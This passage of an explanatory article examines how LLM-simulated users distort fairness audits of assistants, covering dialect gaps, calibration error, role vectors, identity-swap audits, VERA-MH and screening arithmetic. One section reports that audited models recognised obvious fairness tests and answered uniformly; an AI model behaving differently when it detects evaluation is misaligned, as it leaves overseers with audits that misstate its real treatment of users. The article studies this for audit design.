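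Among participants aged 18–34, differences between countries were small, and none was statistically significant. Agents succeeded at 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria.

Because the study included no Black speakers of Standard English, it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. It also can't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups that it didn't adjust for, such as income. Its definition of success is also narrow. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran tau-Bench with 451 Americans and a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and asked participants afterwards whether the agent had completed their task. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures to be successful. So an 11-point gap in the benchmark's score may not mean an equal gap in the share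 of customers who leave satisfied.

### Calibration error between people and simulated users

To compare people with the simulator, Seshadri and colleagues first ran every task five times with GPT-4o playing the user as well as the agent. The agent could succeed in none of the five runs, in all of them, or in some number in between, which gives six levels of difficulty from 0% to 100%. They chose three tasks at each level. Their measure, adapted from one that checks whether a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy, is:

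calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |human success at level i − simulated success at level i|

Here wᵢ is the share of the human conversations that used tasks from level i. For Americans as a whole, the error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the simulated user never succeeded, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, an error of 30.8 points. On tasks where the simulated user succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded 39.0% of the time, an error of 21.0 points. These two errors average 25.9 points. If the signs were kept, the errors would largely cancel and average 4.9 points, so a simulator can get the overall success rate about right and still be wrong about most kinds of task.

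Part of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. With only five runs, some tasks score 0% by bad luck and would do better if run again, with people or with the same model. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks that scored 0% would succeed about 14% of the time in later runs, and a simulator that behaved exactly like people would have a calibration error of about 9 points. Zhou and colleagues, who grouped their tasks differently, found an error of 8.1 points between two sets of human participants. The 11.7 points for speakers of Standard English may therefore be close to the best this design allows.

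The 20.3-point calibration error for AAVE speakers is harder to attribute to chance. Random errors partly cancel when groups are pooled, and for speakers of Standard English the pooled error is lower than the average for the three age groups (11.7 against 12.9). For AAVE speakers the pooled error equals the average, which means that at each level of difficulty the simulator was wrong in the same direction for every age group. But the simulated results were the same for everyone, so any difference in calibration between the dialects must come from the human results, and AAVE speakers' larger calibration error is therefore not a separate finding from their lower success rate.

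### One simulated user for everyone

Those simulated results were the same across groups because the simulator was given no information about the groups. Seshadri and colleagues had removed identity cues from the instructions, changing "Yusuf Rossi" to "User b63", along with hints about character, such as being detail-oriented. They did the same for the human participants so that they wouldn't be playing someone else. The dialect and age results therefore show how a generic simulated user fails, but not whether a simulator told to be a 60-year-old Black woman would have done better or worse.

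A generic simulated user can't show a gap between groups, however realistic it is. The simulated success rate was 50% because of how the researchers chose the 18 tasks. That is close to the 50.6% rate for speakers of Standard English but 10.6 points above the 39.4% rate for AAVE speakers. No single figure could match both groups, since its errors for the two would always add up to at least 11.2 points.

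The researchers tried demographic prompting for countries on a small scale, giving the simulated user a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya, and hardly changed for Nigeria. The success rates were 55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8%, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points over five runs, so the differences between them may be noise. Even the improvement for India is doubtful. Adding the name and city moved the simulated success rate further from the human one (46.2%), and the error fell only because the results for tasks of different difficulty matched the human results more closely after the researchers re-sorted the tasks. The conversations contained no obvious stereotypes or cultural references. Nobody has run the corresponding test for AAVE in this setting.

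### What real users do that simulated users don't

In the human conversations, the clearest clue to the dialect gap is how often the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, for example by exchanging an item for the wrong model. This happened in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with speakers of Standard English. The length and politeness of the messages don't explain the gap. Speakers of both dialects wrote about 12 words per message, asked questions in 10% to 12% of messages, and used polite words such as "please" in 19% to 20%.

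GPT-4o may have misread the dialect, or some participants may have left out details or agreed to the wrong option. Seshadri and colleagues did not test which of these happened. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator, and attributed 62.2% of the human failures to the user, compared with 40% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood the task, were ambiguous, or did only part of what the instructions asked. These behaviors could plausibly differ between groups, and simulated users show them less often.

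Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with their human participants and describe the simulated users as an "easy mode" for the agent. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. People were polite in 15.3% of messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, a customer who wanted to return an air purifier was asked for his details and gave only a name and a postcode. He wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method, and thanked the agent after three messages. When the agent made mistakes, people became curt or accusing, while simulated users tended to apologise and suggest something else. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

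It takes only a little arithmetic to see how this can erase a disparity. Suppose users in group g leave out a necessary detail in a share m(g) of conversations, and the agent succeeds more often when it has the detail:

success for g = success with the detail − m(g) × (success with the detail − success without it)

Say the rates are 80% with the detail and 30% without, and that younger users omit it 10% of the time and older users 30%. Success is then 75% for younger users and 65% for older ones. A simulated user who never omits anything succeeds 80% of the time at any age. Now let the developer test a response that asks for the missing detail, which raises success without it from 30% to 70%. The change helps real younger users by 4 points and real older users by 12, a differential impact of 8 points. In the simulation it helps nobody, so the developer may well drop it. (All these numbers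 are invented.)

Zhou and colleagues did not break their results down by group. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares whole sets of real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, including emotion, language, identity and errors. A developer with enough real conversations from each group could repeat this comparison separately for each.

### Measuring assistant bias inside the model

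The usual explanation for such obliging simulated users is assistant bias. Companies train language models to be helpful and complete tasks, and the models still behave this way when they play the customer. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

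They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots and had a model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. For each conversation they subtracted the assistant activations from the user activations, and then averaged the differences:

user role vector = average of (activations as user − activations as assistant)

Both reflections are about the same conversation, so its topic should mostly cancel, leaving a vector that points from assistant to user. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits tested pointed the opposite way, and the strongest of these were accommodating, rational and cooperative. Adding the vector to the model's activations while it wrote made its requests shorter and more casual.

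They also measured the bias in behaviour. When the model played a student in maths tutoring, 75.1% of its messages contained a clarifying question, compared with 37.1% for real students, and 3.6% showed a misunderstanding, compared with 21.5%. In another test, models read 735 real conversations in which the user had eventually given up, and predicted after each reply whether the user would stop there. GPT-5.4 predicted giving up in 26.0% of the conversations and identified the right moment in 3.9%. If one group of users gives up sooner than another, a simulator like this is unlikely to show it.

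Jeong and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt to test whether a profile of the user would help, using profiles from RealUserSim. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), RealUserSim uses a model to extract demographic attributes, instructions about behaviour and example messages from real conversations. With only a goal in the prompt, the simulator's average position along the user direction was −1.69, where a higher number is more user-like. Adding demographics raised the average slightly, to −1.65, but the simulator's position then declined faster as the conversation went on. A detailed description of writing style lowered the average to −1.80.

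Style profiles can help simulators despite the lower score. In the tutoring test, a judge model rated the simulator's messages on a five-point scale for similarity to a particular student's real messages. Adding a profile of that student's writing, behaviour and knowledge raised the rating from 2.57 to 3.43. The vector seems to capture what users have in common, and a specific user can differ from the average. Pushing the simulator hard along the vector brought the rate of misunderstandings to 18.9%, close to the human rate. But it also raised the rate of mistakes to 24.7%, compared with 9.7% among real students, and made the individual profiles harder to recognise. This makes it poorly suited to comparing groups, because the developer wants to measure differences between users.

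Instructions about behaviour also have mixed effects. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, it became less polite, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator only to limit its polite phrases. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, the group with the larger error, and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard English. Real AAVE speakers were just as polite as the others, so the simulator had not become more like them in particular. The simulator's success rate had dropped from 50.0% to 46.7%, and a lower rate is a better match for a group that succeeds less often, whatever caused the drop.

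### Style cues instead of group labels

If disparities come from how people write, a developer could vary the writing without naming the group. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this. It takes a question from an existing benchmark and has a model write the conversation leading up to it, in the voice of a certain kind of user. The user's tone, either assertive ("Straight to the point.") or apologetic ("Sorry to bother you."), stands in for gender. The user's style, either simple words and short sentences or formal language, stands in for education. The program also varies the user's first language, among 18 options, and whether the user has health insurance.

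The researchers then ask the original question word for word and count how many answers that were correct without the conversation become incorrect with it. They tested nine models on health questions and on harmful requests that a model should refuse. When the conversation included cues of style or first language, the share that became incorrect reached more than 17% on the health questions and 12.5% on the harmful requests.

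It is hard to know how much of this is due to the kind of user. Any earlier conversation may distract a model, and Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of the cues. The models' answers also vary from run to run. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would lose about 10% of its correct answers on a second attempt, even if nothing changed. The results are also not split within each cue, so they don't show whether apologetic users got worse answers than assertive ones.

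The design also leaves out much of what went wrong in the shopping tasks. Because the final question never changes, no simulated user forgets a symptom or phrases the request ambiguously. The design can therefore test for unequal answers, but it does not estimate how different users fare.

*StabilityBench* uses stereotypes on purpose. Kondrup and colleagues say that their styles do not reflect real properties of gender or class and are meant to trigger whatever stereotyped inferences the assistant makes. This is reasonable for testing an assistant, but it would be a mistake to read the same results as a comparison of women and men, because the link between women and apologetic openings is an assumption built into the prompt. First language and insurance are not really conveyed through style, because the simulated user states them in the opening message.

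Dialect is a better test of whether style can replace a label, because linguists have recorded how people use it. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared text from three small models with 272 interviews of AAVE speakers and about 110,000 tweets. For the interview comparison, they prompted the models to respond as an African American man or woman from a given city telling their life story. For the tweet comparison, they asked for everyday messages in AAVE.

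The life stories were full of absent fathers, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army. The tweets had few such stereotypes. This suggests that the group label leads to more stereotyped content than the dialect does, although a tweet has less room for a life story, and the prompt for tweets suggested harmless topics like music and sports.

The grammar was wrong in both, and different models erred in different directions. In the interviews, real speakers used "ain't" in 85 of every 10,000 sentences, while Gemma 2 used it in 254 and GPT-4o-mini in fewer than one. Real speakers used multiple negatives, as in "I don't never have no problems", in 515 of every 10,000 sentences, while the models ranged from 23 to 231. So a style cue can produce its own caricature by exaggerating one feature of the dialect and underusing others.

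Model-written African American English can sound authentic to readers even when it uses some constructions less often than real speakers do. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated it as roughly on par with human writing on many linguistic measures, and as clearly distinct from mainstream American English. But if simulated users underuse multiple negatives, an agent that misreads them would encounter too few for the test to reveal the problem.

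## What the errors do to a fairness audit before deployment

A fairness audit tests whether an assistant serves some groups of users worse than others. Before release, the developer has few or no real conversations with the new version, so a model often supplies part of the user's side. Where a caricature can affect the result depends on how much the model supplies.

| Audit | What the developer varies | What the simulator supplies | Where caricature can enter |
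|---|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | The user's name or stated identity | Nothing | The judge that compares the replies |
| Simulated conversation | The description of the simulated user | The user's messages | The messages and the judge |
| Simulated outcome | The description of the simulated user | The messages and what happens to the user | The messages, the outcome and any judge |

### Changing only the name or stated identity

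Researchers used identity swaps before language models existed. In a 2004 experiment, two economists sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with White-sounding names such as Emily received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name from earlier chats.

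Most fairness research at the time concerned people a model evaluates, such as job applicants. Eloundou and colleagues studied fairness towards the user, which they call first-person fairness. They drew on 1.1 million first messages from real chats, generated replies as if the user had a name typical of a particular gender or race, and had GPT-4o compare the replies.

The comparison has to allow for chance, because ChatGPT can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose someone asks for project ideas, and ChatGPT suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtract one from the other:

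net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

For gender, the net rate in randomly chosen chats was below 0.1% for all six models tested. The rate was highest for requests to write a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. Every other model stayed below 1% on all tasks. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race. The measure seems able to detect bias, since it gave rates 3 to 12 times higher for versions of the models from before reinforcement learning.

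No model plays a user in this design, but the judge, GPT-4o, can still introduce stereotypes. When the researchers told GPT-4o which reply had gone to which group, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, contradicting its first judgment. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and asking GPT-4o which reply would stereotypically go to which group. Its ratings then correlated with average human ratings at 0.86 for gender, but at 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The reassuring result for gender is therefore much better supported than the one for Hispanic users.

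This strengthens the doubt about the psychological-risk study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, whose judge also saw each user's demographics.

Later audits have looked at tone. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each preceded by one of eight identities, such as a younger male immigrant professional. Neither model refused anyone. However, GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men, using words like "might" and "could", and the sentiment of Llama's replies varied more widely between identities. Both models were old by then, and the audit measured the wording of the replies, not how people reacted to them. One extra "might" in a 135-word reply raises the hedging rate by 0.74 per 100 words, and a reader may not notice it.

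A much larger test suggests that the format of an audit can matter as much as the names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models assessed job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. (The difference between these two figures could be chance.)

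The models also detected obvious tests. When given one file under four names, one for each race, or files that differed only in a hobby, they ranked all the candidates equally every time. Asked in an open question what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These equal rankings are therefore no evidence of how a model treats applicants whose files really differ. A simulated user who announces that he is a younger male immigrant professional may similarly hint to an assistant that it is being tested.

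An audit's conclusion can also depend on which cue it uses to signal a user's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. The cue had a milder effect in a study by Eloundou and colleagues. Rates of harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as high when ChatGPT had the user's name in its memory as when the user had written it in their custom instructions, but the same tasks had the highest rates either way.

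A more basic limit of identity swaps, which Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, is that they hold constant how people write and what they ask about, although both differ between groups. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, suggests that this could leave out a lot. On two of the platforms it covers, Character.AI and Replika, what users brought to the conversation changed the chatbot's behaviour more than who they were.

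A swap also can't test a conversation past the first reply. If a different name changes that reply, the real user's second message may no longer make sense. To continue, the developer needs a new second message, which a user simulator usually writes.

### When a simulated user writes the messages

An assistant can infer a user's demographics from hints, without a name or a label, and adapt its responses to them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studied this behaviour, called implicit personalisation. The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates, such as a user saying they often eat a certain food and asking what else to try. Some conversations mentioned neutral items, such as bread, while others mentioned items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men.

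To see what three small open models had inferred about a user, researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from a model's internal activations. The users never mentioned their race, but after six rounds of stereotypically Asian content, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% when the content was neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%.

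Stereotyped content could outweigh what users said about themselves. When White users talked to Gemma about things associated with another race, the probe classified them as that race more often than as White. The same happened to non-binary users who mentioned stereotypically male or female interests. Llama was less affected, but the probe still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of its conversations.

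The effect on replies was weaker and depended on the question. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly for the user's race or gender. But when a user who had made stereotypically Asian requests asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not measure whether the replies got worse, but they cite earlier evidence that models give longer and more detailed replies to users they take to be men.

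Caricatured users can distort a fairness audit by adding demographic cues to their messages. Simulated 80-year-olds in *CoMPosT* brought up learning and technology when the topic was food. An assistant that reads such messages may infer that the user is elderly and change its replies, while a real 80-year-old who asked only about food would have given no such cue.

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant leaves out the deadline for disputing a bank charge in 50% of conversations in which the user mentions struggling with technology, and in 10% of other conversations. Younger users never mention struggling with technology. Only 10% of real older users mention it, but 70% of simulated older users do.

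| Users | Mention struggling with technology | Don't get the deadline | Gap from younger users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0% | 10% | |
| Older, real | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Older, simulated | 70% | 38% | 28 points |

The simulated gap is seven times the real one. The audit has still found a genuine fault, because the assistant should not leave out the deadline when a user admits to trouble with technology. The developer should fix this, but it would be a mistake to report that the assistant fails more than a third of its older users.

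The error can also go in the opposite direction if simulated users write more clearly than real ones, as in the study where speakers of African American English had less success with a shopping agent than a generic simulated user did.

### A mental health audit that leaves out race

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) removed some labels altogether because of the risk of caricature. The audit tests whether chatbots respond safely to people who may be suicidal. One model plays the user, the chatbot replies, and another model judges the conversation using questions written by clinicians, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human help.

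Clinicians decided how many of the 100 simulated users would be at each level of suicide risk (30 high, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none). The designers assigned other characteristics, including age, gender and financial stress, at random, but they gave the users no race and kept their names out of the prompt. Belli and colleagues worry that the model would otherwise stereotype people, especially those who belong to several groups at once, instead of simulating them accurately. They warn that simulated users "might just reinforce harmful stereotypes", and they consider this more serious when the simulation is used to decide whether a chatbot is safe.

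Leaving race out of the prompt prevents a false difference between racial groups, but VERA-MH then can't detect a true one either. Age and gender remain in the prompt, so it could still produce false differences for those groups. The published scores don't compare groups, and the sample is too small to support much of a comparison. If 20 of the 100 simulated users were over 65, about six would be at high risk. With the recommended two conversations each, any claim about how chatbots treat older people at high risk would rest on about 12 conversations.

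Belli and colleagues have better evidence that the judge is accurate than that the simulated users are realistic. Clinicians rating the same conversations agreed with each other at 0.77 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge agreed with them about as well. But all the conversations were simulated, and a judge can rate these correctly even if no real person in crisis would write that way.

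Early versions of the simulated users didn't write like real users. They wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. New instructions made their messages shorter and let them leave when the conversation stopped helping. Clinicians have also rated the conversations for realism, but Belli and colleagues advise caution about those ratings because it is unclear what to compare the conversations with. Clinicians are most familiar with transcripts of talking therapy, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

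### Simulated outcomes and shared errors

In a simulated-outcome audit, the simulator also generates the outcome, such as whether the user followed the instructions, bought the right product or felt better. Errors in the estimated effects of responses are therefore added to the errors in the simulated messages. Reading the replies can help a developer find the source of a gap. If simulated users aged 28 and 74 receive equally good replies but only the younger ones succeed, the gap comes entirely from the simulator's assumptions about how 74-year-olds react. Those assumptions may be right, but the audit provides no evidence for them.

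The problem may be worse when models from one family play the assistant, the user and the judge. Suppose the family associates old age with confusion. The simulated older user acts confused, the assistant replies with very simple instructions, the simulated user thanks it, and the judge rates the reply highly for adapting to the user. A real 74-year-old who wanted a normal answer would find the reply patronising, but the audit misses this because all three models have the same bias.

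A developer might take agreement between the simulated user's rating and the judge's score as confirmation. How much it confirms depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each of them misses a share p of bad replies, and their misses have a correlation of ρ:

share of bad replies that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each check misses 30% of bad replies (p = 30%), the share that both miss is 9% if their errors are unrelated, 19.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 30% if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second check adds nothing.

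This argument is mostly from first principles, because it isn't known how strongly such errors correlate when the audit concerns demographic groups. But it is common to use the same model in more than one role. The hindsight study by Liang and colleagues used one model for both the customer's behaviour and the outcomes, and GPT-4o was both shopper and agent in the dialect study. The overlap in VERA-MH is partial, as Grok 4 suggested some of the simulated users' phrases and was also one of the chatbots tested. The cost estimate by Belli and colleagues assumes that Claude and GPT models play the users and the judges, and the tested chatbots include newer Claude and GPT models.

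Using a different model family for each role seems sensible but may not help much. Eloundou and colleagues tried judges from the Llama and Claude families on replies by OpenAI's models and concluded that they did not agree substantially better with human raters than GPT-4o did. The largest Llama model reached a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings for Hispanic names, about double GPT-4o's, but with about 50 pairs of replies per comparison, that could partly be luck. Developers train all these models on similar text from the web, so models from different companies may well have learned the same stereotypes.

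### Three wrong verdicts

A false alarm is a reported gap that doesn't exist among real users. It can delay a release or waste money, and the developer may also create a disparity by trying to remove one. Suppose the audit wrongly reports that people over 65 can't follow the usual instructions for disputing a charge, so the developer makes the assistant give a shortened version to anyone who seems old. Real older users, who could follow the usual instructions, now get less information than other users, as does a 40-year-old whom the assistant takes for 70 because of their hobbies.

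An audit misses a harm when a real gap between groups doesn't appear in the simulated results. Because the results look equal, the developer releases the assistant and may cancel a human study that would have found the problem. Unlike a false alarm, a missed harm gives the developer nothing to investigate. The first evidence may be complaints, and people who had trouble making themselves understood to the assistant may be less likely to complain successfully.

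The audit can also detect a real problem but attribute it to the wrong group. For example, a response may fail people with little formal education, while the simulator, which associates difficulty with age, shows older users failing instead. (When Chen, Zhu and Zheng had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer American survey questions, it made the wrong group the most extreme in half of the comparisons.) If the developer rewrites the response for older users and repeats the audit, the simulated older users succeed and the measured gap closes, but people with little education are no better off. This seems the hardest of the three errors to discover from inside the simulation, because the repair appears to work.

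All three become more serious if the developer uses the estimates to train the assistant as well as check it. In the invented insurance example, a gentle reply raises wellbeing by 0.4 points relative to a blunt one for both younger and older users, but the simulator estimates 1.2 points for older users. Suppose the gentle reply also leads some people to pursue a hopeless claim, which the developer counts as a loss of 0.8 points.

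| Users | Estimated benefit of the gentle reply | Cost | Net reward | Reply the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, real and simulated | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Blunt |
| Older, real | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | Blunt |
| Older, simulated | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 | Gentle |

From the simulator's estimates, the assistant learns to tell younger people the truth about their claim and to comfort older ones, whereas accurate estimates would have led it to be blunt with everybody. Older people lose time and money because the assistant has tailored its replies to a stereotype. Another audit with the same simulator would wrongly show that training had made older users better off.

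### How many reported gaps are real

Errors in individual comparisons add up when an audit covers many groups and responses. Suppose a developer makes 100 comparisons, and real users differ in 10 of them. The audit detects five of those differences and wrongly flags 36 (40%) of the other 90 comparisons. These rates are assumptions, but the 40% is plausible. In the five experiments by Park and colleagues, demographic simulation reported 12 differences out of a possible 30, and participants showed none of the 12.

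The audit then flags 5 of the 10 real differences and 36 of the other 90 comparisons. Of its 41 flags, only 5 are real, or 12%. In general, if a share π of comparisons contains a real difference, the audit detects a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest:

share of flags that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Before the audit, each comparison has a 10% chance of containing a real difference. A flag raises that chance to 12% (5 of 41 flagged comparisons), and the lack of a flag lowers it to 8.5% (5 of 59), so the developer learns almost nothing from either result. If the audit also names the wrong group in two of the five real cases it flags, only three of its 41 flags are correct.

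Simulating more users won't solve this. In a human study, a larger sample makes a chance difference less likely to look real, but a caricature is a systematic error. If the simulator portrays older users as helpless, 10,000 simulated conversations will show that helplessness with more statistical confidence than 100 would. Corrections for testing many comparisons don't help either, because they also deal only with chance.

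The developer also can't calculate d and f from the audit alone. Vohra and Ravikiran show how to estimate similar rates for an identity swap. To check for missed differences, they planted disparities of known size in the models' rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. To check for false alarms, they included placebo comparisons, in which the candidates' names all came from the same demographic group.

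Testing an audit that uses simulated users with a planted flaw or a placebo would probably make the audit look more reliable than it is. To plant a flaw, a developer could make the assistant leave out a deadline for older users and check whether the audit detects it. But if simulated users are better than real ones at finding missing information, the omission might not lower their success rates, and if they are too helpless, it might lower them too much. A placebo test could compare simulated users born in odd years with those born in even years. It would rarely produce a false alarm because models have no stereotype of people born in odd years, so its low error rate would not apply to comparisons by age or race.

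### Simulation as a screening tool

A developer who doesn't trust the flags can still use them to choose what to test on people, much as Zhu and colleagues recommend. How well this works depends on the error rates. In the example, suppose the developer can test 20 of the 100 comparisons on real people and these tests are always right. Choosing the 20 at random would find two of the ten real differences on average.

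| Share of real differences detected | Share of other comparisons flagged | Flags | Share of flags that are real | Real differences found with 20 human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 41 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 20% | 26 | 31% | 6.2 |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5 | 53% | 5.6 |

In the first row, the simulation is hardly better than choosing comparisons at random. In the other two, it roughly triples what the developer learns from the same budget, although more than two thirds of its flags in the second row are false. A simulator that is far too inaccurate to judge fairness by itself can still be worth using to choose human tests. In the last row, the developer tests every flagged comparison and uses the remaining tests on randomly chosen unflagged ones. Testing unflagged comparisons is also the only way to discover what the simulator misses.

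There is direct evidence that screening finds ordinary faults. In *SAGE*, Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested business chatbots using simulated customers with access to the company's own documents, such as product lists. In tests of a sales chatbot, conversations with the simulated customers revealed an average of 38.6 distinct faults, compared with 14.0 for conversations with people. Experts read 50 replies that the automatic judge had scored low and found faults in 94% of them. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops this kind of simulator, so independent tests would be welcome.

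The customer descriptions contributed less to this success than the company's documents did. The simulation still found 29.0 faults without the profile of the company's ideal customer, but only 13.6 without the documents. For the simulated users, knowing what to ask seems to have mattered more than having a detailed identity.

The 94% also doesn't apply to differences between groups, which Shea and colleagues did not test. An expert can confirm from a transcript that a chatbot failed to give a product's weight limit, but can't confirm from transcripts that older customers fare worse than younger ones, because that depends on what real older customers would have written and done.

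A tutorial by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, makes a similar distinction. Participants perform a task in the role of an assigned person, compare their choices with those of a simulated user, and try to explain any discrepancy. It may arise because the model departed from its description, the description was ambiguous, the task was underspecified, or the human interpreted the role in their own way, or it may be random variation. Ma and colleagues treat this comparison as a way to diagnose problems, not as statistical validation, and warn that unchecked simulators can amplify demographic biases.

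The case for simulation is strongest where human testing would be unethical. Belli and colleagues considered having people pretend to be suicidal and chat with the systems, but even role-play raises ethical questions, and it is slow and expensive. Their simulated test costs around $220 per provider.

Such a test can be useful even if the simulated users are not very realistic. If a chatbot tells a simulated user how to obtain a lethal drug after that user has mentioned wanting to die, the reply is dangerous whether or not a real person would have phrased the request that way. The developer can fix the problem without knowing how often it would occur, but comparing groups requires knowing how often real users in each group would receive dangerous replies. If the chatbot gives more dangerous replies to simulated men than to simulated women, the developer has a reason to examine the replies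 to both, but cannot yet conclude that real men are at greater risk from the chatbot.

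## Ways to reduce the distortion and how well they work

Remedies range in effort from changing a few words in the prompt to running a new study with human participants. Most aim to make simulated people more accurate, individually or on average, but a remedy can do this and still leave a comparison between groups badly wrong.

### Interview-style prompts and names

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine common ways of telling a model whom to play. The prompt could address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person, or present an interview in which the person had already answered questions about race and gender. Each format had three versions, which identified the group by a plain label, a label with its category ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only a title and surname, such as Ms. Garcia. The study covered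 five open models and 15 groups defined by race and gender.

The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, 100 for each prompt. The researchers counted marked words, those significantly more common in texts for one group than in texts for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). They measured variety within each group as the average distance between the embeddings of its texts.

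Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least variety, and Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also scored poorly. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. Using names and using the interview format each reduced the number of marked words in all five models, and using names also nearly eliminated language switching.

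Names and interviews also made the groups more equal. For self-descriptions by Llama-3.3-70B, the study's regression implies that the number of marked words had a standard deviation across groups of 14.3 with a plain label and a direct instruction, 8.4 when a name replaced the label, and 3.1 when an interview also replaced the instruction.

This is a clear reduction in caricature, but it doesn't show that the texts became more accurate, because Lutz and colleagues did not compare them with real people's self-descriptions. They reasoned that race or gender alone shouldn't determine how people describe themselves, so they counted fewer differences as better. A prompt that erased a real difference would also have scored well.

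A separate task compared simulated answers to 100 survey questions with human answers. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance between them was 0.14 with a direct instruction and a label, and 0.12 with a label in an interview (lower is better, and random answers scored 0.25). Using names in an interview, the wording that most reduced stereotypes in free text, also gave 0.14, so it didn't make this model's opinions more accurate than the direct label did.

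With labels and categories, the interview format lowered the distance from 0.17 to 0.14 for White men and from 0.13 to 0.11 for Black women and Hispanic women. These distances measure accuracy within each group, so they don't show whether estimates of the gaps between groups became more accurate. That depends on whether the groups' remaining errors lie in the same direction or in opposite ones, and they could do either.

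Names also have practical limits. Models sometimes interpreted a surname associated with Black Americans as French, and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. A surname also can't show that someone is blind, and it gives little indication of age. The interview format can convey any attribute, although Lutz and colleagues tested it only for race and gender.

Rewording a prompt is likely to change the results even when it doesn't make the simulation more accurate. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversing the order of the answer options changed 9.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to American survey questions, and rewriting the profile as a sentence changed about 9%. Running an identical prompt twice changed only 1.1%. A developer who tries nine prompts and keeps the one that gives the most plausible gap between groups is therefore likely to select the result they already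 expected.

### Simulating real people from interviews and surveys

A developer can also simulate a real person instead of an invented one by giving the model what that person has said about themselves. Park and colleagues did this with two-hour interviews and long surveys. They checked each simulation against the same person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, after removing questions that overlapped with the prompt. The last two rows before the human benchmark come from a smaller model that they trained on other participants' answers.

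| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Short self-written paragraph | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
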